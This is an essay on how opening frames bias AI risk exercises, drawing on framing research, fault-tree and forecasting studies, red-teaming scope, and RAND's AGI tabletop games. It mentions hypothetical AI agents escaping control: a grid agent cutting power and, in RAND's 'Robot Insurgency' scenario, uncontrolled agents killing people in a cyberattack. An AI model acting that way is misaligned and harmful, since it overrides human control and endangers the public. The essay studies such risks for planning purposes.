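# How the starting frame of an AI risk exercise shapes its conclusions

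## Risk exercises, starting frames and path dependence

Governments, AI companies and research institutes often study the dangers of artificial intelligence through risk exercises, which are structured processes that a group uses to identify, judge or argue about risks. A group may act out a crisis around a table, attack a model to find its weak points, write a formal argument that a system is safe, or describe several possible futures and plan for them. Every exercise has to begin with a starting frame, which is an account of what could go wrong, who or what causes it and what counts as a response. The worry is that this frame determines what participants conclude, without anybody having decided that it should.

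In an invented incident, a power network fails on a January evening and four million people lose electricity for nine hours. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human intervention, was running the network and opened about forty circuit breakers in twelve minutes. Staff needed half an hour to regain manual control. The logs show that some of the agent's instructions came through a contractor's maintenance account. The week before, a neighbouring state had threatened retaliation in a trade dispute. The network company had installed the agent months ahead of schedule because a competitor already had one.

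Suppose the organisers introduce this as a technical failure, in which harm arises because an AI system does not do what its makers intended. Participants will ask what the agent was trying to achieve, how the company had tested it and why the manual override was so slow. Somebody will raise loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The recommendations will probably concern testing and off-switches.

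Under a misuse frame, harm arises because a person or group uses a working AI system to do damage. Participants want to know who held the contractor's password, and the police and security staff do most of the talking. Under a political-conflict frame, harm arises from rivalry between states, companies or factions over AI. Participants then consider the neighbour's threat and the company's haste, and they argue about whether to accuse the neighbour and what would happen if they were wrong.

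The facts are the same in all three versions, but the maintenance account plays a different role in each. In the first it is a source of confusing input, in the second it is evidence that identifies the culprit, and in the third it may be planted evidence.

Published lists of AI risks disagree on where an event like the blackout belongs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and rivalry between states has no heading of its own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, has five categories, with loss of control mainly under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks". A facilitator who used either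 list would already have taken a position on what kind of event the blackout was.

### How the four kinds of exercise proceed

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles, such as minister or network operator, and talk their way through an unfolding scenario. The organisers read out an opening situation, the players decide what to do, and the organisers then release new information, which completes one turn. After the last turn, the players usually step out of their roles and discuss what happened. The opening briefing helps set the frame, and so does the choice of roles, since a game without a foreign minister will produce little diplomacy. Later turns can also shape the frame. *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a design for browser-based cybersecurity exercises, lists heavy reliance on predetermined scripts among the weaknesses of the traditional format. If the organisers have already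 written the third turn as a continuing cyberattack, players who concluded in the first that the agent had malfunctioned will learn that they were wrong.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. An organiser picks the system, decides which harms count, writes instructions and gives the testers access. The testers attack, somebody judges which attacks succeeded, and the developers repair what they can. The scope sets the starting frame through written or unwritten limits on which systems, actors and harms the exercise examines. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the model behave badly to a single named area of risk. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a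 discovery". For example, testers told to find ways for an outsider to hijack the grid agent may never learn that it misreads a frozen sensor.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers start with one top-level claim that the whole case has to support, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The top-level claim sets the frame. If the network company claims that its agent will never disconnect a substation without human confirmation, it needs test logs and an analysis of the software. If it claims that no outsider can use the agent to cut the power, it needs evidence about passwords and contractors. A reviewer could refute either claim without considering the neighbouring state.

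A scenario workshop is a meeting that builds several descriptions of possible futures, usually from a few chosen uncertainties. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses language models as the experts, but the opening steps would suit a human panel too. The panel names the factors that matter, gives each a few possible states and judges how those states affect one another. A computer analysis then traces pathways through the combinations. Any resulting figures depend on what the panel agreed at the start, so the starting frame affects them through the choice of factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ranging from stagnation to acceleration in AI capabilities. Participants who start from these scenarios will have plenty to discuss about the speed of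 progress, but they will discuss relations between countries only if somebody adds that topic.

### Framing, anchoring and path dependence

Three ideas from psychology and social science describe how a beginning might pull on an end.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) defined a decision frame as a person's conception of the options, the outcomes and the conditions that connect them. In their best-known problem, a disease is about to kill 600 people. One group of students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. A second group had the same two options, but described by the number of deaths. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option,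 in which 400 people would die. This is a framing effect, a change in judgement that comes from the presentation alone.

A clean framing experiment has to keep the information constant, which is harder in a risk exercise than in a classroom questionnaire. An organiser who calls the blackout sabotage tells the players, or at least hints, what caused it, and it is reasonable for them to act on that hint.

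Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a first value or idea when making later judgements. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reports that even a meaningless number can have this effect. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in groups who saw 10 and 45 per cent in groups who saw 65. Payment for accuracy did not weaken the effect. The experiment tested only estimates of quantities, so it does not show whether a story about the cause of a blackout would influence a committee in the same way.

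The third idea, path dependence, concerns processes more than individual judgements. A process is path-dependent if its result depends on the order of early steps, and not only on the total evidence considered. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, complained that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters", and set out stricter definitions in *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006). In one of his examples, jurors announce their opinions one after another. If each juror considers only how many have said guilty and how many innocent so far, the order of those opinions has no effect beyond the tally. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of path. If jurors also give weight to who spoke first, the process is path-dependent.

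Page also separates what happens during a process from where it settles. In a long workshop, what people say in the second hour may depend heavily on the first, but the group may still arrive at the recommendation it would have reached anyway.

### An urn with three kinds of ball

The Pólya urn, a simple mathematical model, illustrates how much an early step can affect the outcome. It is not evidence about how people behave in discussions.

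Suppose an urn contains three balls, one for each frame. You draw one at random, put it back along with another ball for the same frame, and repeat. Each draw represents someone interpreting the incident through one of the three frames. The added ball represents whatever that interpretation leaves behind, such as a heading on the whiteboard or a decision to call a particular expert.

At the start each frame has an expected long-run share of 1/3. Suppose the first draw is technical failure. The urn now holds two technical balls out of four, a share of 1/2, and the expected long-run share is also 1/2. To see why, let a frame have *a* balls out of *n*. The next draw raises its share to (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1) with probability *a*/*n*, and otherwise lowers it to *a*/(*n* + 1). The average of the two is

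[*a*(*a* + 1) + (*n* − *a*)*a*] / [*n*(*n* + 1)] = *a*/*n*.

So the share changes from draw to draw, but on average it stays at its current level, and a jump at the first draw therefore lasts, on average, into the long run. A single run can still end at almost any share. If there is one ball of each of the three kinds at the start, then before the first draw every possible long-run split is equally likely.

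If the urn instead starts with ten balls of each kind, a first technical draw makes 11 of the 31 balls technical, so the expected technical share rises only from 33.3 per cent to about 35.5 per cent. If the analogy holds, a starting frame has less influence on people who bring more experience of the subject. It should therefore sway engineers who have spent twenty years on blackouts less than a panel of newcomers.

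By Page's definition, the Pólya urn is not path-dependent, and he counts its use as a standard example of path dependence among the common misunderstandings of the subject. The chances of future draws depend on how many balls of each type have been drawn, but not on the order. Drawing technical, misuse, misuse leaves the urn with the same contents as drawing misuse, misuse, technical: two technical balls, three misuse balls and one for political conflict. The first draw still matters because it makes similar draws more likely.

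Order does matter in another of Page's urn models, the Burden of History process, because earlier draws keep gaining weight. After three draws, the first has added four balls, the second two and the third one. If the urn starts with one ball for each of the three frames, the sequence technical, misuse, misuse gives technical failure five balls out of ten. The same three contributions in the order misuse, misuse, technical give it two out of ten. A risk exercise would behave like this if participants sorted each new fact under the first interpretation, so that this interpretation gained weight with every fact they added.

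An early lead can also fade, as in what Page calls the Balancing Process, where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. A chair who answers every technical point by asking for a political one does something similar.

### The order test

One way to test any risk exercise for path dependence is to ask whether the same people would reach the same conclusion if given the same material in a different order.

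An experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper shows how a starting point can shape an estimate. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The true answer is 40,320, so even the better estimate was too low by a factor of about eighteen. Agreement across orders would therefore show that the order did no harm, but not that the answer was right.

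The content of a briefing or the rules of a game can produce results that look like order effects but aren't. If the briefing states that investigators have confirmed sabotage, a group that recommends tighter access control is responding to the scenario it was given, and changing the order of the papers should make no difference. If the rules only allow players to patch the software or restrict access, players cannot agree to a treaty, whatever the order of events.

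An exercise can also limit its scope legitimately. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that military uses of AI bring risks and are an important part of AI safety governance, but states that it does not examine them. Readers therefore know what is missing and why. A limit becomes a problem when organisers don't state it, or when somebody later cites the absence of military risks as a finding.

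The choice of participants can have the same effect as a starting frame. In pilots of a training exercise described in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), participants with a legal background went quickly to privacy and non-discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers given the same task and material began with technical robustness and safety. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's view that a frame comes partly from the wording of a problem and partly from the norms, habits and character of the person deciding. If an organiser invites only engineers to the blackout exercise, changing the order of the briefing papers may make little difference. To detect the effect of the engineers' shared background, the organiser would have to run the exercise with different people.

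Participants can encounter the blackout for the first time only once, so the test needs comparable groups who receive the same material in different orders, which is called a crossover design. Real exercises seldom include one. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and surroundings for dangerous microbes. Small groups first proposed useful AI capabilities, then played attackers trying to exploit them, and finally worked out how to put them into use safely. The organisers think that opening with benefits gave the groups a reason to preserve the technology and look for fixes. That is plausible, but every group followed the same order, and starting with the attacks might have left participants less keen on the technology. The organisers had also told everyone the full sequence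 in advance, which they think made people franker about misuse, so the order is only one possible explanation for the constructive mood.

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) outlines a study that would come closer to a comparison. Analysts would work through a simulated influence campaign in stages under one of three conditions, and in one condition they would first consider who is behind the campaign. The study would measure, among other things, how often analysts name a culprit too early. It would compare methods of analysis rather than the order of questions alone, and it is so far only a proposal.

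### Causes that the usual frames miss

An exercise can pass the order test and still miss the main cause of a risk if that cause lies outside every frame it uses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, make this argument about the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a system misbehaved or a person abused it. The remedies then address that step too, for example through more careful engineers or restrictions on dangerous technology. But an earlier situation may have pushed competent and well-meaning people towards a risky choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call examining that situation the structural perspective, and compare it to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

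Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

After the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An inquiry that stopped at the vision system would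 have recommended better cameras or software. The example does not refute the narrower view, because one engineer who left the brake on might have prevented this death. The structural claim is that the same pressure could lead different engineers to a similar choice and cause another crash.

Each perspective also draws on different experts. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people worried about misuse look to fields such as biotechnology, which have long experience of research that can be used for good or harm, while people worried about accidents look to machine learning scientists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians. The starting frame can therefore determine who is invited, and the people invited then keep the frame in place. In the blackout, the structural fact is the company's rush to match its competitor, which a room of engineers and police officers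 could easily overlook.

The structural label also introduces a bias. In the discussion under the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Adding a category changes what a group is likely to overlook without guaranteeing that it will overlook less.

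Accident investigation has the same difficulty. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals. Each manual rests on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used models that the paper classes as complex linear, and the factors were generally people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concludes that the causes investigators find reflect the model's assumptions, and that those causes typically become the problems people fix. An investigator who applied such a list of factors to the blackout would have headings for the contractor and the override, but no obvious place for a trade dispute between two governments.

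This is a strong argument about method but weaker evidence about behaviour, because the three researchers studied manuals and did not watch investigators at work. The fault-tree experiments, in which people judged lists of possible causes with some branches missing, come closer to observing behaviour. A manual's influence is also not an order effect, because its headings will shape the findings whichever one the investigator starts with.

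Later work suggested that an investigation's method only partly determines its result. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) argued that the remedies investigators recommend depend on more than the causes of the accident. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) attributed investigators' systematic failure to address some issues to gaps in their methods and to work pressure when they use them. For example, an investigator with three other open cases might never reach the manual's page on commercial pressure.

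## Experiments that changed only how a risk was presented

An investigation manual with no heading for commercial pressure does harm only if the investigator fails to notice the gap. Psychologists have used fault trees to test how well people notice such gaps. Engineers draw these diagrams to work out how a system could fail. The failure is at the top, the main groups of causes branch off below it, and each branch divides into more specific causes. The last branch is usually a catch-all for causes the designer did not list.

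### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked participants to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimate how many belonged to each branch of a diagram of causes. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Other participants did the same task with a pruned tree that lacked three of the named branches. Removing branches from the diagram does not change why cars fail to start, so people using the pruned tree should put the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems".

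College students hardly adjusted for the missing branches. With the full tree, they put about 8 cases in 100 under "all other problems" and about 39 under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined. When the experimenters removed those three branches, "all other problems" should have grown to about 47, but it grew only to 14. Students assigned most of the missing cases to the remaining branches, and the battery's share alone rose from 26 to 43.

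Experienced garage mechanics did better, but their estimate for the catch-all category still grew by only about half as much as it should have. They presumably knew that ignitions fail, but they didn't allow enough for ignition failures when the diagram left them out.

Fischhoff and colleagues also changed the tree without removing anything. Adding detail made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made its causes seem more important, and participants assigned more cases to the two halves together than to the undivided branch. A facilitator could produce this effect by accident. For example, a list of causes for the blackout might have separate entries for software errors, sensor errors and a faulty override, but only one for politics. Participants would probably give technical failure a larger total than if it also had a single entry, even though both lists cover the same causes.

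### Why the missing causes stay missing

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate "all other problems". The first is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Causes come to mind less easily when their heading is missing from the page. The second is ambiguity about where one branch ends and the next begins. Somebody who sees no ignition branch may count a dead spark plug under "other engine problems". The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the diagram knew the subject and left out only rare causes. To isolate availability, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed people coming up with causes.

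These explanations have different implications for a risk exercise. If the availability explanation is right, participants fail to think of causes missing from the list. The ambiguity explanation is less worrying, because participants may still discuss a cause under an odd heading. Engineers might talk about the network company's haste under "inadequate testing" and reach much the same recommendation. If the credibility explanation is right, participants are drawing a reasonable inference from the organiser's choice of headings, as players do when an organiser hints at sabotage. The organiser could correct the problem by saying that the list is incomplete.

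Dubé-Rioux and Russo had already found evidence for availability in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). They replicated the underestimate with managers and reduced it by having the managers generate more causes themselves. This gave the managers no new information about how complete the original list was, so credibility alone would not explain the improvement.

A facilitator could apply this remedy with very little effort by asking each participant to write down several causes that the briefing does not mention before anyone discusses the blackout. But people can only add causes they know about, and a group of engineers may add more technical items to an already technical list. Given the result about split branches, breaking "all other problems" into named pieces may also increase its total even if the total was not too low to begin with. The full tree in the car experiments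 provides a benchmark, although one based on other people's opinions rather than garage records, but nobody has a full tree for AI risk.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The largest effect of presentation on an estimate of AI risk comes from a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. The survey accompanied a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions) took part in the tournament. For comparison, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

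The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then asked the same pool of people to complete the phrase "1 in X". This time it also showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

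| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, odds beside examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. In a world of eight billion people, that is a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270. A government that weighed costs against benefits would treat these as completely different problems.

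However, two things changed at once, and either could have caused the drop. The first was the format, which went from percentages to odds. Somebody who wants to say "very unlikely" on a percentage scale may write 1 or 2 because those are the smallest whole numbers, while "1 in X" lets them go much lower. The second was the addition of the examples, which could have anchored the answers. To separate the two effects, the institute would have needed some people to see the examples but answer in percentages, and others to answer in odds without seeing the examples. The graduates also all gave percentages first and odds later, so the survey was not a crossover design.

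In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a follow-up that gives some idea of how the examples affected answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only have wanted to convey that the risk was very low. If they only wanted to convey that, their answers were closer to rankings than to probabilities, and multiplying them by the world's population makes little sense.

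Percentages can be just as hard to interpret. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then suggested about 15 per cent, more than twice the experts' median estimate for extinction from all causes.

It is unclear how much the odds format would have changed experts' estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's announcement of its report, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. Another commenter pointed out that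 a smaller effect could still be large. If a superforecaster's estimate dropped a thousandfold, the drop would be far smaller than the public's, but the new figure would still have quite different implications for policy.

The survey also can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Karger proposes comparing formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Using the most accurate format to estimate extinction risk would still require assuming that people make the same kinds of errors about AI as they do about bee stings.

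### Every task and every occupation

The wording of a question can affect how AI researchers answer it, even when it is about their own field. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Its forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, but the survey remains useful because AI Impacts often gave different wordings to random subsets of respondents.

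The survey's best-known discrepancy concerns two definitions of human-level AI. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50 per cent in 2116. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do all tasks should also be able to do all occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in the 2016 wave, in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than the date for all tasks.

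Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. It is a framing effect if the two definitions describe the same event, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after respondents had forecast the automation of four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations. The gap would then be an effect of question order, which is the kind of effect that matters most for a risk exercise. AI Impacts did not vary the order, so the gap can't be attributed to it.

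The same survey contains a less famous but much cleaner comparison. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and named the number of years until each applied. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within each. A person with consistent beliefs should give matching answers in either format. For machines that can do every task, the respondents who named years reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years, and those who named probabilities reached it after 34. The published date of 2047 combines both formats. AI Impacts would have announced something like 2040 using only the first format, or 2057 using only the second. The gap between those dates is larger than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that made the results newsworthy.

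Two of the survey's questions about extinction come close to comparing starting frames. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should receive lower estimates. But 51 per cent of respondents to the narrower question gave a probability above 10 per cent, against 47 per cent for the broader one. That would fit the car experiments, where naming a cause made people give it more weight. With 661 and 1,321 respondents, though, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude only that naming loss of control did not lower the estimates as it should have.

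Some changes of wording had no effect. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI systems, and their answers were no different from those of the other half.

The survey also contained something like a fault tree. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 respondents eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved. The list included false information, dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. It had no entry for war between states or for a race between them to build AI. Respondents could add a scenario under "other", but only 115 (about 9%) did. Typing an answer takes more effort than ticking a box, so the rest may have had other worries they didn't report. The results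 therefore provide a good deal of information about misuse and technical failure but almost none about political conflict.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as coming soon.

### Three futures to choose from

One response to such problems is to survey the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects and anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys. It suggests that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. But repeating a survey doesn't correct for the effects of wording that stays the same. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022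 and 2023.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each person and half from disagreement between people. Neither figure would show whether a question's wording had pushed everyone's answers in the same direction.

In November 2025 one of the panel's questions led to a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users are strongly interested in AI risk. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected that this was already very ambitious, and that the question offered no scenario in which progress more or less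 stopped. The critic argued that calling the least ambitious option "slow" would raise people's idea of normal progress.

One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose the slow one. A longer list of scenarios would have covered more possibilities but made the survey more tiring, and other questions in the panel covered a wider range. Some people even thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author added that the panel included framing tests and that their results would follow.

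The reply shows that everyone had a suitable option, but the options may still have influenced the answers. People given a pruned fault tree also had a suitable option, "all other problems", and used it too little. To measure the influence of the slow scenario, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a stagnation scenario at the bottom.

Later events have weakened the claim that the slow scenario was unrealistic. The critic had put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. In the panel's eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR put a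 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A baseline that turns out to be realistic can still have influenced people, by pulling their answers towards the truth.

The answers to the same question were also misreported, in a way that looks like a framing effect. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. The institute had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

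A forecaster's best answer to that question can differ a good deal from the forecaster's own probability. Let *p* be the probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and *b* the share who would call progress rapid even if it wasn't. The expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose a forecaster believes that *p* is 0.23, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2. The expected share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. The institute scored answers by their squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. This forecaster, who thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely, should therefore have answered 36 per cent. At least one respondent later admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so it is hard to know what the average answer of 23 per cent means.

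The institute corrected the wording in both the report and the announcement. It defended the unusual format on the grounds that people may not agree in 2030 on how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panelists' votes. In the eighth wave, it asked a less confusing question about how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer was 80 per cent.

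### From single forecasters to a room of people

All of these people answered alone, most in a questionnaire, and gave a number. A risk exercise usually involves discussion and ends with recommendations.

The finding about missing branches is probably the one that applies best to risk exercises, because organisers routinely hand out lists of causes, harms and roles, and participants have to notice for themselves what is absent. The mechanics' results show that practical experience helps only partly. Discussion might help more, because one person can mention the ignition and remind everybody else, but it might help less than expected if the organiser chose the participants with the same list in mind.

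The drop from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million is a weaker guide to how a frame would affect an exercise, because most of the graduates had presumably never put a number on human extinction before, while a minister or a network engineer arrives with opinions and responsibilities. The AI researchers are a better comparison, and a change of format doubled their estimate of the time to human-level AI. But Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people who disagree tenfold about the size of a risk might still support the same policies. If so, a starting frame could change a group's estimates without changing its recommendations. A group could also agree on how likely another blackout is but disagree about whether to call the police or the foreign ministry.

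The institute's tournament gives some evidence of how discussion affects first judgements. Participants made private forecasts, then debated them online and could win prizes for arguments their teammates found useful. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash", and thought news during the tournament might explain part of the experts' change. People with firm views evidently don't give them up easily in a debate, which suggests that an organiser's opening remarks would not easily change their minds either. But both groups worked from the same questions, so the tournament could not reveal any influence those questions had on everyone.

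A later project by the institute brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. For a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. This change is not a framing effect, because the two questions have different correct answers. Even so, the question a facilitator opens with can determine what the group argues about. Starting with 2100 would lead to a quarrel about whether AI is dangerous, while starting with the next 1,000 years would show that the two sides mostly disagree about timing.

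None of these studies gave similar groups the same material with different opening frames and compared their conclusions. One practical obstacle is that such a comparison requires many people. A survey of 900 people yields 900 separate answers. If the same 900 people discuss the blackout in groups of nine, the members of each group influence one another, so the experimenter has only 100 independent conclusions to divide among the technical, misuse and political openings.

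## RAND's crisis exercises: one format, several opening crises

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its defence work, has run a long series of tabletop exercises about AI in which the format hardly changes but the opening crisis does. We can therefore see what many groups concluded after following much the same procedure from very different starting points. The series is not an experiment, though, because RAND did not design it to measure the effect of the opening.

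RAND calls the sessions "Day After AGI" exercises. Some people define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, and others as AI that can quickly become superhuman. Rich Girven of the RAND team wrote in October 2025 that the team had completed 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people in each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the web page for the series, now reports hundreds of sessions.

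### Two hours as the president's advisers

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND chose to study crises. They doubt the US government can deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be very large and are hard to predict in detail. They expect policy to develop through incidents that demand a response. An exercise can at least show what officials would wish they had prepared.

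A session usually has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In the national security scenarios, they play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their office but can depart from them. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

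In turn 1 an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve and how. The players have some courses of action to consider, which RAND wrote beforehand but presents as coming from their staff. In turn 2 the expert reports new developments, which usually make the crisis worse. At the end the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first response, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

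Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later compare the notes from several runs. They look for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wanted, and the playbooks, or prepared plans, that somebody ought to write. They include capabilities that the discussion only implied, which leaves some room for interpretation.

Some of the starting frame is therefore the same in every security scenario. The players are American officials, so they begin with what a crisis means for the United States. The analysts are looking for missing capabilities and plans, so each report will list things for the government to build or write. If a group wanted the government not to intervene, its view would be hard to fit into such a report. Comparing the scenarios can't reveal the influence of what they all share.

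### Different crises, different priorities

Three more RAND reports share the main title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover the Two Moonshots scenario, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover Viral Uplift, and Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) cover two scenarios about the economy.

| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | Prominent conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China plans a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; a US company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support | 6 | Understand advanced AI at home and abroad; create a framework for working with AI companies |
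| Robot Insurgency | An unexplained cyberattack kills 26 people; the culprits turn out to be uncontrolled AI agents | 4 | Trace attacks quickly; protect infrastructure; have a response plan ready |
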